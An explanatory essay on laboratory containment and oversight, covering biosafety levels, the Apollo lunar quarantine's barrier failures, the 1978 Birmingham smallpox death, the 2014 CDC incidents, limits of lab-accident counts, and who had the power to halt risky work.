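A risk group rates a microbe, while a biosafety level (BSL) describes a laboratory and how people work in it. Risk Group 1 agents, for instance, do not cause disease in healthy adults, according to Florida State University's *Risk Groups and Associated Agents from the NIH Guidelines*. Both scales run from 1 to 4 and the numbers are often the same, so people easily confuse them. But the danger also depends on what the staff are doing. Laboratories that grow the COVID-19 virus work at BSL-3, while those that only run routine diagnostic tests on patients' samples can work at BSL-2.

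Genetic engineering separates the two scales further. In November 2025 the biosafety committee at the Wadsworth Center, New York State's public health laboratory, considered a project on a protein from pneumococcus, a bacterium that can cause pneumonia. According to the center's *IBC Meeting Minutes* (2026), the project belonged to an NIH category for putting DNA from Risk Group 2 agents into harmless microbes. The staff therefore grow a harmless microbe with a piece of pneumococcal DNA. The NIH Guidelines allow similar work with DNA from Risk Group 3 agents at BSL-2.

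The World Health Organization's *Laboratory biosafety manual, 4th edition* (2020) bases barriers on a risk assessment. Staff consider the agent, the procedure and their own competence, then judge how likely an accident is and how bad it would be. WHO concluded that earlier editions had led people to assume that an agent's risk group determined the laboratory's biosafety level. Under the 2020 edition, every laboratory meets core requirements. If these are not enough, staff add "heightened control measures", and they use maximum containment for the most dangerous work.

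Changes in technology were part of the reason. Many laboratories now diagnose infections with the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which detects a microbe's genetic material. WHO considers this far safer than growing the microbe. A clinic that only runs PCR tests does not need a room designed for large cultures. If a poor country builds one anyway, it may struggle to maintain the fans and filters.

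This change can easily lose the advantages of fixed levels. An inspector can check whether a door closes or air flows inward more easily than whether a risk assessment is sound. The people who write the assessment also usually want to do the experiment. The United States has kept the four levels, although its manual now makes risk assessment of each protocol the core principle, according to the CDC. The Asilomar participants had already made each investigator responsible for deciding whether an experiment needed more containment than its class required.

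### Air in or air out

Nobody could describe a lunar organism, so NASA could not match its barriers to an estimated hazard. Its planners assumed that dangerous microbes existed on the Moon and copied the strictest methods used for infectious agents on Earth, according to NASA's *Apollo Lunar Quarantine Program*. Inside the Lunar Receiving Laboratory, staff handled samples in vacuum chambers and Class III cabinets. The surrounding rooms formed a second barrier, with sealed walls and lower air pressure than outdoors. Exhaust air from the cabinets passed through a filter, an incinerator and another filter. Staff sterilised liquid waste with steam before it went to the space centre's sewage plant.

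Geologists, by contrast, wanted to keep Earth's air away from the rocks, because their measurements could detect tiny traces of contamination. If a cabinet leaked, this aim conflicted with containing the lunar material. If the pressure inside was lower than in the room, the leak would draw in dirty air and spoil the sample. If the pressure was higher, clean nitrogen would flow out and protect the sample, but it could carry lunar dust with it. Allton, Zeigler and Calaway (2016), in *Evolution of the Lunar Receiving Laboratory to the Astromaterial Sample Curation Facility*, call the choice of pressure the most difficult technical decision in planning the laboratory.

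NASA put protecting the Earth ahead of keeping the samples pure, and the samples were less pure as a result. The vacuum chamber leaked and let in contaminants from the laboratory, according to NASA's (2016) slides on the building's history. The chemicals staff used to kill microbes could also contaminate the samples. Engineers preferred to sterilise the vacuum system with heat because formaldehyde and ethylene oxide would have left residues.

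Other laboratories move air in both directions. A Class II cabinet uses separate air streams to protect the worker and the sample, but its open front makes it unsuitable on its own for the most dangerous agents. In a BSL-4 suit laboratory, air flows out of any tear in the suit, while the room draws air in. NASA could in principle have put a high-pressure sample box inside a low-pressure room. The room would have contained any leak, but the people working in it would have been exposed.

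After its quarantine programme ended, NASA designed and built a new facility between 1972 and 1979 solely to keep the lunar samples clean. It could leave out protection for the Earth only because it no longer thought the samples might contain life. A laboratory for Martian rocks would have to protect both the samples and the Earth.

### Why 21 days

The length of a quarantine also has to match the hazard. A scientific committee advising NASA recommended 30 days for lunar material, according to Carter. The Interagency Committee settled on at least 21 days for the crew, counted from when they left the Moon. It reasoned that most disease agents on Earth cause visible symptoms within 21 days of exposure, and that most agents able to cause fast-moving epidemics can also spread to another person within that time.

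This reasoning works better for a fast epidemic than for disease in general. Hepatitis B often takes two or three months to cause symptoms, and rabies can take longer. HIV usually takes years to cause serious illness, yet it spread around the world. There was also no particular reason to expect a lunar microbe to develop at the same speed as microbes that evolved alongside people.

NASA held the lunar samples for 50 to 80 days, depending on the results of biological tests. An astronaut who had breathed lunar dust could therefore go home one or two months before scientists outside the laboratory could receive the same dust. Daily medical checks gave some protection, but they might have missed a slow infection.

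### When barriers fail together

Designers use several barriers because each one can fail. Suppose an organism has to get past three barriers, and each fails once in 100 times. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in 100 × 100 × 100 times, or once in a million.

Now suppose that one event in every 1,000 disables all three barriers at once. The total chance of escape becomes

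0.001 + 0.999 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.001001,

or about one in 1,000. The shared cause has made an escape roughly a thousand times more likely. Better barriers hardly help: if each failed only once in 1,000 times, the total would still be about one in 1,000. Even the third barrier adds little, because with only two the chance would have been about 1.1 in 1,000. Halving the frequency of the shared cause, however, would cut the total almost in half.

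Barriers can fail together from a shared cause, such as a power cut that stops all the fans in a building, or careless staff. When NIH consulted outsiders on its draft Guidelines, the lawyer Peter Barton Hutt objected that physical containment depended too much on fallible people. He argued that only biological containment could be relied on where there was any real risk. Singer defended using both, because each could make up for a failure of the other.

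Hutt was right that physical barriers depend on people, but he expected too much of the biological barrier, which people also have to maintain. A technician who picks up the wrong strain of bacteria removes that protection. The draft Guidelines called for regular tests to confirm that the weakened bacteria still carried their mutations. Still, using weakened bacteria in a sealed room protects against more kinds of accident than adding a second fan, because a power cut can stop both fans but does not make the bacteria any stronger.

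NASA's planners decided that saving a life took precedence over quarantine. If an astronaut had become critically ill, staff would have broken quarantine and taken him to the nearest suitable hospital. But severe illness was also one of the most likely signs that he had brought back a dangerous organism, so the same illness could have both indicated the hazard and ended the containment.

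## Where barriers failed and how the failures became known

The barriers in NASA's lunar quarantine failed when gloves tore, drains overflowed and a steriliser leaked. No crew fell ill from lunar material, so NASA never had to choose between saving a sick astronaut and keeping the quarantine. Because the failures hurt no one, outsiders could learn of one only if somebody noticed it, wrote it down and let others read the record.

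### Rehearsals in Houston

Staff at the Lunar Receiving Laboratory first rehearsed a mission in late October 1968, nine months before Apollo 11. The gloves through which they handled samples failed many times. In December, an inspection team led by NASA's John Hodge listed 140 deficiencies to correct before the first landing. One inspector came from Fort Detrick, so the team had some experience of containing real pathogens (Mangus and Larsen, *Lunar Receiving Laboratory Project History*, 2004).

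Hodge was inspecting the whole operation, so not all of the 140 deficiencies were leaks. Carter reports that Hodge also found the management "generally sloppy" and the scientists' plans for handling samples vague. A full rehearsal on 3–29 March 1969 was a better test of the barriers. Every laboratory had at least one break in containment during its work. In a real mission, the equipment failures would have sent almost everyone working there into quarantine. Apollo Explorer's history mentions scores of faults, most minor but some critical.

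Historians disagree about how bad this was. Carter calls the rehearsal a disaster, while Mangus and Larsen consider it successful on several levels and better than the earlier ones. A rehearsal that finds holes in gloves is useful if the holes are gone by the time of the mission, but the evidence on whether they were is mixed. NASA held another rehearsal in June, which Mangus and Larsen call successful overall. According to the National Research Council, the technical staff thought it had gone no better than the one in March, but the interim director called it a success.

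Hodge had suggested testing the building with the bacterium that causes Q fever, an illness that rarely kills but can put people in bed for days. It spreads easily through the air, and fewer than ten bacteria can infect someone. NASA managers objected strongly, and the Interagency Committee also advised against using dangerous microbes. They had good reason not to risk an outbreak in Houston weeks before the launch, but the risk was serious only if the laboratory might leak. They could have tested much of the same thing with a harmless stand-in, like the one Fort Detrick used in its glass-dish experiment. In February 1969, during a test with mock contaminants, a filter let them out into the car park.

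### An open hatch in the Pacific

NASA originally planned to lift the capsule onto an aircraft carrier with the astronauts still inside, then connect it to a containment facility on board. In October 1966, NASA discovered that no carrier in the US fleet had a deck crane rated to do this in rough seas, so the astronauts would have to climb out while the capsule was floating. The capsule would also vent air at about 10,000 feet on the way down. Engineers studied a filter for the vent but rejected it because it would have weighed 30 pounds.

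NASA argued that this was safe because little would be left in the cabin air to escape by the time anyone opened a vent or a hatch. During the three-day journey home, the air would circulate repeatedly through canisters of lithium hydroxide, which studies had shown would trap particles the size of bacteria, and the astronauts would vacuum the cabin.

The weak point was dust that had settled on surfaces such as spacesuits and seats. A filter can remove only the particles that reach it, and settled dust may come loose when somebody moves. The Interagency Committee raised the problem in April 1968, but NASA had already committed to the mission plan. The National Research Council calls the vacuum cleaning ineffectual.

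On 24 July 1969, Navy swimmers attached a flotation collar to the capsule and passed isolation garments in to the crew, so the hatch was open before the astronauts had put the garments on. The respirator filters could stop 99.98% of very fine particles, but this was little help if the rest of the garment leaked. The astronauts found saltwater inside the garments when they undressed, which suggests a leak.

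The Interagency Committee approved a recovery plan that gave any organism in the cabin a way into the air and the sea. The swimmers broadly followed the plan, including spraying disinfectant around the vents and the hatch, so the committee was in one sense right to be satisfied that the recovery had involved no break in containment. A count of departures from the plan would miss this escape route because the plan itself allowed it.

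### Seventeen days in Houston

On 25 July, the day the samples reached Houston, a photographic technician picked up a film magazine that Buzz Aldrin had dropped on the Moon and found his hand covered in black dust. He was already in quarantine, so he cleaned himself and stayed there. About ten hours later, NASA told the press. The astronauts left quarantine on 10 August.

Laboratory reports describe a series of smaller failures over the following days:

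- On 27 July a bag of lunar samples leaked, and a drain overflowed in the room intended for the capsule.
- On 28 July a cabinet glove tore on a quail cage. The quail were among the animals that biologists were exposing to lunar dust.
- On 29 and 30 July gas bubbled up through a bathroom fixture, urinals and drinking fountains.
- On 2 August an instrument punctured another cabinet glove.
- On 3 August the vacuum chamber suddenly lost its pressure difference.

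Two accidents in the same period sent people into quarantine. A glove on the vacuum system ruptured and exposed two technicians, and a leaking autoclave exposed four more people. Apollo Explorer's history dates these accidents to 1 and 5 August, though other accounts differ by a day.

The bubbling drains may have been more serious than the torn gloves. A torn glove releases dust into a sealed room, but gas coming up through plumbing suggests that air was moving along pipes, possibly between areas the walls were supposed to separate. The reports do not establish that any lunar material travelled that way.

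Degroot (2023), in *One Small Step for Man, One Giant Leap for Moon Microbes?*, used archives to show that the failures were more extensive than historians had realised. In a passage IFLScience quotes, he concludes that the microbes most likely to have evolved on the Moon would probably have infected the astronauts, escaped into the Pacific and got through the laboratory's barriers. Scoles reports his finding that the failures were "largely hidden from the public".

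The problems continued with Apollo 12, when a cut glove in the vacuum chamber exposed a group of people to lunar material on 2 December 1969. Eleven of them joined the astronauts in quarantine. According to the National Research Council, others in the area fled before the guards arrived. The number of people quarantined is therefore lower than the number exposed.

### Why the Apollo counts differ

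Carter, who was counting something different from Degroot, is much kinder in his judgement. He writes that the laboratory "functioned well as a containment facility" during Apollo 11, with two breaks that sent six people into quarantine. NASA's *Biomedical Results of Apollo* (1975), which counted something different again, goes further. It accepts that there were a few leaks but denies that any compromised biological containment.

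| Account | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NASA | Failures that compromised containment as a whole | None |
| Carter | Breaks in the Houston laboratory that sent staff into quarantine during Apollo 11 | Two, affecting six people |
| Degroot | Failures at any stage, including the recovery at sea | Numerous |
| National Research Council | Routes by which an organism could have escaped, and breaches that staff did not report | The Pacific, Houston and "many" unreported breaches |

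The laboratory's primary barrier was its cabinets and vacuum chambers, and its secondary barrier was the sealed rooms around them. A torn glove broke only the primary barrier. If the exposed technician then went into quarantine and the room stayed sealed, NASA could say that containment had held, while Carter would count one break. The glove puncture on 2 August also breached a barrier, but neither count includes it.

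Totals for the number of people involved are just as easy to misread. Scoles reports that 24 workers were exposed to lunar material and had to be quarantined. That is four times Carter's figure, probably because it covers nearly everyone in the living quarters, most of whom were meant to be there. Apollo Explorer's history lists 12 support staff who moved in as planned before the astronauts arrived. Adding the three astronauts, the doctor and technician who travelled with them, and the six people from the two accidents gives 23, which is close to Scoles's total.

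The writers also had different positions and sources. Richard Johnston, listed first on NASA's quarantine chapter, had been responsible for getting the laboratory certified, so he was partly assessing his own work. Carter had once worked in the laboratory but was an archivist by the time he wrote. He thought it debatable whether the building could have contained a deadly organism, and he repeated a story that cockroaches were seen leaving and re-entering it. The National Research Council attributed the unreported breaches to poorly motivated staff but gave no number for them.

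The strongest evidence that the Apollo quarantine failed comes from the recovery in the Pacific. Nobody disputes that the capsule vented air and that swimmers opened its hatch before the astronauts had put on isolation garments. The evidence from Houston is less conclusive, because most of the recorded failures were in the primary barrier and do not show that anything passed through the secondary one. But an organism that reached the ocean would already have escaped, so the National Research Council's conclusion that the quarantine failed does not depend on how many gloves tore in Houston.

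### Birmingham, 1978

A laboratory that holds pathogens can learn of a breach when somebody falls ill. On 11 August 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, became unwell. She worked on the floor above a smallpox laboratory. Doctors did not diagnose smallpox until 24 August. The diagnosis was unlikely because the last known natural case had occurred in Somalia the previous October. Parker died on 11 September. Her mother caught smallpox from her and survived, and Henry Bedson, who ran the laboratory, took his own life while Parker was ill.

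A government inquiry led by the bacteriologist R. A. Shooter concluded that the virus had come from Bedson's laboratory, where staff had handled a matching strain in late July, at about the right time to have infected her. The inquiry considered three ways it could have reached her: an air duct, contact with a person and contact with a contaminated object. It thought the duct most likely. The Health and Safety Executive prosecuted the university, which was acquitted after experts disputed the duct explanation. Investigators could therefore be fairly confident that a barrier had failed, but could not say which one.

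An earlier warning came in 1966, when another photographer at the medical school caught a mild form of smallpox and an outbreak followed in the surrounding region. Later inspections did not prevent the second accident. Government advisers had visited Bedson's laboratory and allowed it to continue, even though its facilities fell well short of the expected standard. Bedson told the World Health Organization that the amount of smallpox work was declining, when it had risen as he tried to finish his research before the laboratory closed. Inspectors who can examine a laboratory's rooms often still have to rely on its staff to learn how much work goes on there.

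### Three discoveries in 2014

Within about a month in the summer of 2014, the US government disclosed three failures in its own laboratories, none of which made anyone ill.

In the first case, scientists in a high-containment laboratory at the CDC in Atlanta treated anthrax bacteria with a chemical to kill them, saw no growth on a test plate after 24 hours, and sent samples to laboratories with fewer precautions. About a week later, a scientist noticed bacteria growing on a plate still in the incubator. The agency initially said that as many as 75 employees might have been exposed. The bacteria left containment because staff believed they were dead, not because the airflow or filters failed.

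The CDC then disclosed that its staff had accidentally contaminated a relatively mild bird flu virus with the far more dangerous H5N1 strain and, in March, shipped the mixture to an Agriculture Department laboratory. Scientists there became suspicious when their chickens died, and told the CDC's influenza laboratory in May. The CDC's leaders did not hear about it until July, after the anthrax incident had made the agency look harder at its own safety.

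In July 2014, workers clearing a cold storage room on the NIH campus in Maryland found six vials of smallpox virus, apparently from the 1950s. Two still contained live virus. Under an international agreement, only one laboratory in the United States and one in Russia were supposed to hold the virus. No inventory or inspection had picked up the vials in decades, but there is no sign that anything had leaked from them.

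These discoveries owed a lot to luck. If the anthrax plate had gone into the autoclave after a day, the laboratory might never have learned of its mistake. If nobody had needed to clear the storeroom, the smallpox would still have been there. Other failures of the same kind probably went unnoticed, though the three incidents give no way to estimate how many.

### What incident counts can show

*Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell and colleagues, *The Lancet Microbe*, 2024) is the broadest recent count. Blacksell and colleagues searched journals and news reports and found 309 infected people, eight of whom died, and 16 accidental escapes of pathogens. About half of the infections were with *Salmonella* Typhimurium, a common cause of food poisoning.

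This works out at 14 known infections a year. The earlier search of the world's literature found 1,267 infections with symptoms in the 20 years after 1978, or 63 a year. The difference does not establish that laboratories became safer, though they may well have. The reviewers may have searched differently, and journals may be less likely to publish the hundredth case of an infection than the first. An infection also appears in either total only if the patient develops symptoms, a doctor connects them with the laboratory, and somebody publishes the case.

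The expected number of reported infections is

hours worked × infections per hour × share of infections reported.

If reported infections fall by three-quarters, the work may have become four times safer, or it may be just as dangerous as before, with the share of infections reported down from 40% to 10%. Nobody has reliable worldwide figures for the hours worked or the share of infections reported, so the fall alone cannot show which happened.

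Partial counts of containment failures still set a minimum, since unreported cases can only raise the total. For example, researchers in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing caught SARS in laboratories in 2003 and 2004, after the epidemic had ended. The counts also show which microbes and procedures have been involved in accidents. They are a poor measure of the danger, however, because one escape can do more harm than all the others combined. In 2019 a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, released *Brucella* bacteria in its exhaust, and more than 10,000 people later tested positive.

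Since 2015, Canada has required licensed laboratories to report exposures. This is a better system than a literature search because officials can calculate the number of incidents per licence. That rate still depends on staff noticing and reporting their mistakes, and it doesn't account for laboratory size, since a licence may cover a small laboratory or a very large one.

Rare escapes are harder to measure than infections. As an illustration, suppose that each of 60 laboratories has a 0.2% chance of an escape each year, and that the laboratories are independent. The chance of at least one escape in a year is

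1 − 0.998^60 ≈ 11%,

and over ten years it is

1 − 0.998^600 ≈ 70%.

If each laboratory's yearly chance of an escape were 0.02% rather than 0.2%, the chance of at least one escape among all the laboratories in ten years would be about 11%. Ten years without an escape would have a probability of about 89% at the lower rate and 30% at the higher one, so such a record would favour the lower rate by a factor of only three. A single laboratory's record is much weaker evidence, because even at 0.2% a year the laboratory would run for 500 years on average before its first escape.

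Small failures happen often enough for staff to count them. If a laboratory has 20 torn gloves a year and one tear in 10,000 leads to an escape, its yearly chance of an escape by that route is about 0.2%. Staff can count the tears and reduce them by buying better gloves, but they have to estimate how often a tear leads to an escape by testing the other barriers. They can do neither if people don't report torn gloves.

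## Who had the power to stop the work

Staff reported the gloves that tore in the March 1969 rehearsal. The Interagency Committee met in Houston as the exercise ended, and according to Carter, the members from the regulatory agencies were appalled. Apollo 11 was less than four months from launch. The committee considered recommending a delay and decided against it. It is hard to say whether it could have forced one, because its power rested on a threat, a loosely worded agreement and some statutes that did not quite fit the situation.

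### A threat at the border

Three federal agencies claimed a say over returning astronauts. The Department of Agriculture cited the danger to plants, and the Department of the Interior cited its duty to protect fish and wildlife. The Public Health Service had the strongest claim because a law let it make and enforce rules to keep communicable diseases out of the country. In July 1965, its officials wanted NASA to build an isolated station abroad to clear lunar samples before they entered the United States, but NASA talked them out of it.

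At the September 1965 meeting with Goddard, NASA staff asked whether immigration officers of the Public Health Service would admit an Apollo crew if NASA handled it like the crews of Gemini, its earlier programme of flights around the Earth. According to Apollo Explorer, the answer was an emphatic no. A month later Owen Maynard, who ran systems engineering in Houston, told his staff not to give "the standard answer" that weight, cost and schedule ruled out any change, and to assume that NASA had a moral obligation to prevent contamination.

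The threat worked well in 1965, when NASA could still change its plans, but would have been much harder to carry out in 1969. Officials would have had to turn away three national heroes, and by then any organism on board could have reached the Pacific.

The legal basis was also doubtful. Robinson (1970), in *Contamination of Earth's Ecosystem by Extraterrestrial Matter*, a doctoral thesis in law, found gaps in all the relevant statutes. The Public Health Service could detain people arriving from a foreign country or a US possession, but not from the Moon. It could also detain them only for diseases that the President had listed, which excluded any unknown disease. The Department of Agriculture could quarantine animals and objects but not people, and only if it had reason to believe that they were infected. A judge might have interpreted these laws broadly with the whole planet supposedly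 at risk, but nobody brought a case, so NASA never found out whether a court would do so.

NASA had another reason to keep the health officials happy. The Surgeon General, who headed the Public Health Service, had offered to help justify the laboratory to the government's budget office. According to Mangus and Larsen, when congressmen asked why everything had to be in one building, Mueller could reply that the health officials unanimously wanted it.

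### What the regulators signed in 1967

NASA's deputy administrator, Hugh Dryden, proposed an advisory committee. The committee formed in early 1966 without the word "advisory" in its name, because the regulatory agencies refused to be limited to giving advice. They wanted final approval over anything that might affect containment, while NASA wanted them to inspect the laboratory, review plans and offer opinions. The two sides took more than 18 months to reach a compromise, which they signed on 24 August 1967.

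Carter describes this agreement as giving NASA a veto. In his account, the regulators promised not to take any action affecting the lunar programme without a unanimous recommendation from the committee, on which NASA had seats. The agreement's text, which Robinson reprints, only required a regulator to consult the other agencies before acting, unless the committee had unanimously recommended the action. A regulator could therefore consult NASA and then act despite its objections.

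NASA accepted a matching duty. It had to consult the other agencies before changing its isolation procedures, altering the laboratory's plans, or releasing astronauts or samples, unless the members from outside NASA had unanimously recommended the step. In an unexpected event, any agency could act first and explain afterwards. Formally, neither side could veto the other. Each agency kept its existing legal powers, which for the regulators came from statutes written for ships and cattle.

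The committee's terms of reference, attached to the agreement, favoured NASA in almost every practical respect:

- NASA held six of the eleven seats. The Public Health Service had two, including the chairman's, and the Departments of Agriculture and the Interior and the National Academy of Sciences had one each.
- The committee "shall advise" NASA's Administrator, so the word that the regulators had struck from the name came back as a verb.
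- NASA approved the agenda, and a NASA employee had to be in the room.
- The committee would cease to exist on 1 March 1968 unless the Administrator decided to keep it going.

The committee's terms did not provide for votes. If members disagreed, they sent separate reports to the NASA Administrator, with copies to the heads of the other agencies. *Restricted by Whom?* (Pugel 2017), a NASA review of the arrangement, concludes that the agency regarded the committee as advisory throughout.

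NASA also controlled the release of information, although members could answer reporters' questions within their own expertise. This mattered because a public dispute was probably the regulators' best way to put pressure on NASA. Degroot writes that NASA was meanwhile assuring an anxious public that its safeguards were impermeable.

The President could also have refused permission. A 1963 White House directive required agencies to seek his approval, through his science adviser, for experiments that might have large or lasting effects on the environment, and Pugel lists the Apollo launches among its uses. But he was unlikely to refuse, because the White House had made the landing a national goal.

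### Unanimity to stop and unanimity to proceed

The rule Carter describes is useful to examine even if he misread the agreement. Suppose eleven members judge a mission independently, and each has an 80% chance of objecting if the mission is dangerous and a 5% chance if it is safe.

| Rule | Chance of stopping a dangerous mission | Chance of stopping a safe mission |
|---|---|---|
| All eleven must agree to stop | 0.8^11 ≈ 9% | Almost zero |
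| All eleven must agree to proceed | Almost 100% | 1 − 0.95^11 ≈ 43% |
| A majority must agree to stop | 99% | Almost zero |

Under the first rule, a committee of quite good judges lets through ten dangerous missions out of eleven. Under the second, one nervous member can stop a safe one. Accepting this may be justified if a mistaken launch is vastly worse than a mistaken delay, but at Mueller's odds nearly every mission stopped this way would have been safe.

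A simple majority looks much better than either, but only because the calculation treats the members as independent. Six of the real members worked for NASA, and if those six always voted to fly, a majority could never stop a mission. If only the five outsiders voted, and three votes were enough to stop a mission, they would stop 94% of dangerous missions and about 0.1% of safe ones. So changing who voted would have mattered as much as changing the number of votes required.

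NASA and the regulators came closest to requiring unanimous consent in their rules for releasing samples. In January 1967 George Low, the deputy director in Houston, and David Sencer, the committee's chairman, agreed on a short route for ordinary cases. The committee's representative in Houston would certify that staff had followed the quarantine procedures, and the centre's director, Robert Gilruth, would then order the release. But if the tests gave doubtful results, the laboratory could keep the samples until every agency concerned was satisfied, according to Apollo Explorer. An objection at that stage would have delayed geologists by some weeks or months, whereas an objection to the launch might have prevented the landing by 1970 that President Kennedy had promised.

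### The filter and Sencer's two letters

The longest argument was over a filter for the capsule's vent. Houston rejected the idea in 1966, and its engineers were surprised when the committee raised it again in February 1968. That October the committee asked again, this time for a filter with its own fan, and wanted the work "energetically pursued".

By the following March, Wolf Vishniac, the biologist who represented the National Academy of Sciences on the committee, had lost hope. He told Gilruth that opening the capsule at sea made the rest of the quarantine pointless. He added that the committee could not hold Apollo back, and that NASA was using the program's "irresistible progress" to set the restraints aside.

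On 7 April 1969 Sencer, who had succeeded Goddard at what is now the CDC, sent two letters to NASA's Administrator, Thomas Paine.

In the first case, Sencer protested that the plan for recovery at sea violated the concept of containment, and warned that NASA would face severe criticism if organisms escaped. He said the committee had considered recommending a delay, but it asked for a filter on the first mission only if fitting it would not hold up the launch, and on every later mission regardless. Sencer conceded that the theoretical risk was acceptable as long as the crew followed strict cleaning procedures. Carter thinks Sencer did not want to be remembered as the man who kept America from reaching the Moon on time.

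Within three days of the letter, NASA headquarters had told Houston to act on the committee's concerns, according to Apollo Explorer. In May Houston presented a fuller cleaning routine. Besides vacuuming, the astronauts would brush off their suits and keep air flowing from the command module towards the dustier lunar module. Deke Slayton, who was in charge of the flight crews, continued to oppose the filter, arguing that it would make the cabin too hot, and its air too rich in carbon dioxide, for the crew to tolerate for more than 10 or 12 minutes. He also refused to let a ship hoist the capsule with the crew inside, but agreed that they would wear isolation garments. The committee waived the filter and approved the recovery plan in a telephone conference on 19 May. For Apollo 12, it also waived the garments.

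Sencer's second letter was harsher. He wrote that the regulators could not certify the Lunar Receiving Laboratory without drastic changes. He listed 22 actions, complained that the staff were poorly trained, and wanted containment and biological testing to take priority over the analysis of rocks. Gilruth gave his special assistant, Richard Johnston, the full authority of the director's office to get the laboratory certified. Johnston brought in engineers experienced in mission planning to finish writing its procedures.

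Sencer seems to have won more with the second letter, perhaps because he threatened to withhold a signature that NASA wanted, while in the first he had promised not to delay the launch. But the two letters are hard to compare, because Johnston's job covered the recovery as well as the laboratory, and retraining technicians was much easier than altering a spacecraft three months before launch. The threat may also have been weaker than it looked, since NASA had possible fallback sites, including an Air Force medical centre in Texas.

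Apollo Explorer says the committee had the authority to impose its requirements but yielded at least as much as the engineers did. The second claim is more plausible, because nothing in the 1967 documents allowed the committee to impose anything. It won the concessions it did because NASA feared a public quarrel and Sencer was willing to refuse a certificate.

### The last certificate

Mangus and Larsen write that NASA could not have gone ahead with the landing unless the laboratory had been certified in time. That may have been true politically, but the terms of reference did not require the committee's consent for a launch. They let the committee inspect the laboratory just before a mission and recommend approval of its testing standards.

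The certification was mostly paperwork. A team led by Briggs Phillips, the Public Health Service's liaison in Houston, inspected the laboratory on 26–28 May and reported on 5 June. The committee certified the building the same day, according to Apollo Explorer. Carter describes further certificates in which the person in charge of each test area declared it ready for Apollo 11 and the committee was asked to concur. Nobody tested the building with a live infectious agent, and no inspector went back to check that NASA had made the changes it promised.

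The last of these certificates was signed less than 24 hours before splashdown. Apollo 11 had left Earth a week earlier, and Armstrong and Aldrin had been in contact with lunar dust for about two days. Refusing to sign then would not have prevented any exposure and would only have raised the question of where else to put the crew.

An internal memorandum of October 1967 allowed Walter Kemmerer, the laboratory's quarantine control officer, to take "any appropriate action" during the mission if something seriously endangered the public. This power was for emergencies inside the building, and Kemmerer worked for NASA.

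### A regulation for detaining people

On 16 July 1969, the day Apollo 11 took off, NASA published a regulation on "extraterrestrial exposure" that took effect immediately. Federal agencies normally have to give notice of a new rule and invite comments, but Paine declared that doing so would be impracticable and contrary to the public interest. Robinson was not persuaded, because NASA had been discussing quarantine for years.

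The regulation covered any person, animal or object that had touched another celestial body or entered its atmosphere, and anything exposed to them in turn. It gave an example: if A touches the Moon, B touches A and C touches B, all three count as exposed. NASA's Administrator, or officials acting for him, could then:

- quarantine an exposed person on probable cause, with or without a hearing
- decide how long the quarantine would last, with no upper limit
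- post armed guards, and treat anyone who entered a quarantine station as having consented to stay if exposed
- refuse to hand over a detained person even when a court ordered it.

Detainees were to have a reasonable opportunity to telephone a lawyer at the "earliest practicable time". Anyone who wilfully broke the rules faced a fine of up to $5,000 or a year in prison. If the health or agriculture department chose to quarantine someone, NASA would not use its quarantine power, except over its own astronauts, staff and property.

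Robinson argues that NASA did not have the authority to grant itself these sweeping powers. The law that created the agency let it make rules for its own operations, a much narrower power than detaining a passing sailor. The security provisions that NASA cited covered loyalty checks and protecting secrets. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 obliged the United States to avoid harmful changes to the Earth's environment, but Robinson argues that Congress had to pass a law before officials could detain anyone under the treaty.

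NASA had a better case for holding its own people. Congress had paid for the laboratory knowing that astronauts would stay in it, and Robinson accepts this as tentative support for NASA's authority to confine them. But laboratory workers signed a form promising not to sue any individual for wrongful confinement. Robinson takes the form as a sign that NASA doubted its authority, because an agency with clear power to quarantine its staff would not need their permission.

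Robinson thought that Congress had the constitutional power to fix the problem, and he drafted a bill. Without such a law, NASA claimed the right to detain a stranger who had touched an astronaut, but no outside agency had a comparably explicit right to prevent a launch.

### NIH as funder and overseer

Recombinant DNA research was easier to stop. NIH paid for much of the work, so it could block an experiment before it began by refusing to fund it. The NIH Guidelines also required the agency's advance approval for some kinds of experiment. Sencer, by contrast, had to find a way to enforce his refusal.

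NIH existed to promote biomedical research, and its own laboratories did some of the work it was overseeing. Critics of this arrangement in the 1970s could point to the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress voted in 1974 to split it up, largely because the two jobs conflicted. In 1977 Senator Edward Kennedy proposed a separate national commission to regulate recombinant DNA. Biologists lobbied hard against the bill, and it failed. The following year NIH's parent department added more members from outside the laboratory sciences to the committee that advised NIH on the Guidelines.

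There was a good case for leaving oversight with NIH. It had people who understood the experiments, it could revise its rules without waiting for Congress, and universities depended on its funding. But for private companies that took no NIH funds, following the Guidelines was voluntary.

The same conflict arose again over research that might make dangerous viruses more transmissible or more deadly. Under a US policy adopted in 2017, the agency funding such research decided which proposals to refer for a special departmental review. An official who referred a proposal was therefore delaying work that colleagues had already judged worth funding. Outside reviewers could refuse only the proposals that the funder chose to send, although this does not show that anyone improperly held one back.

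### Pirbright, 2007

In August 2007 foot-and-mouth disease broke out on a farm in Surrey, a few miles from Pirbright, where a government-funded institute and a vaccine company both worked with the virus. Investigators concluded that it had probably escaped through the site's old drains. The people responsible for the site had known for years that the drains needed work but had not settled who would pay.

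The Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra) licensed and inspected the site. It was also one of the institute's main customers and relied on the institute to diagnose the disease that had escaped. If Defra's inspectors had closed the laboratories until the pipes were replaced, Defra would have lost that service and might well have been asked to pay for the new pipes.

Defra's problem was different from NASA's. Defra had clear legal power to stop the work and no rival agency to argue with, but using that power would have hurt Defra itself. An independent inspector might not have found the fault in the drains either, since someone would still have had to look underground and insist on an expensive repair. But the inspector would not have been negotiating over the cost of that repair.

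A review led by Bill Callaghan, a former chairman of Britain's health and safety regulator, recommended separating these roles. The Health and Safety Executive, which had prosecuted the University of Birmingham over smallpox, took over inspecting laboratories that handled dangerous animal diseases. Defra remained responsible for policy on those diseases. The Executive already inspected laboratories working with human pathogens, so Britain did not need to create a new agency.

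### An independent biosafety agency

The Risky Research Review Act, which U.S. Senator Rand Paul introduced in 2024 and again in 2025, would create a Life Sciences Research Security Board outside the agencies that fund research. Its members would include scientists and specialists in biosafety and national security. Federal agencies could not fund high-risk pathogen research without the board's approval, and its decisions would be binding. Some biosafety specialists have called for a national agency that would also take over the rules and inspections now divided among several departments.

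The bill would remove the conflict in NIH's position and let the board refuse an experiment before it starts, when refusal is most useful. It would also put the burden on the people who want to proceed, since the experiment would not happen if the board did nothing.

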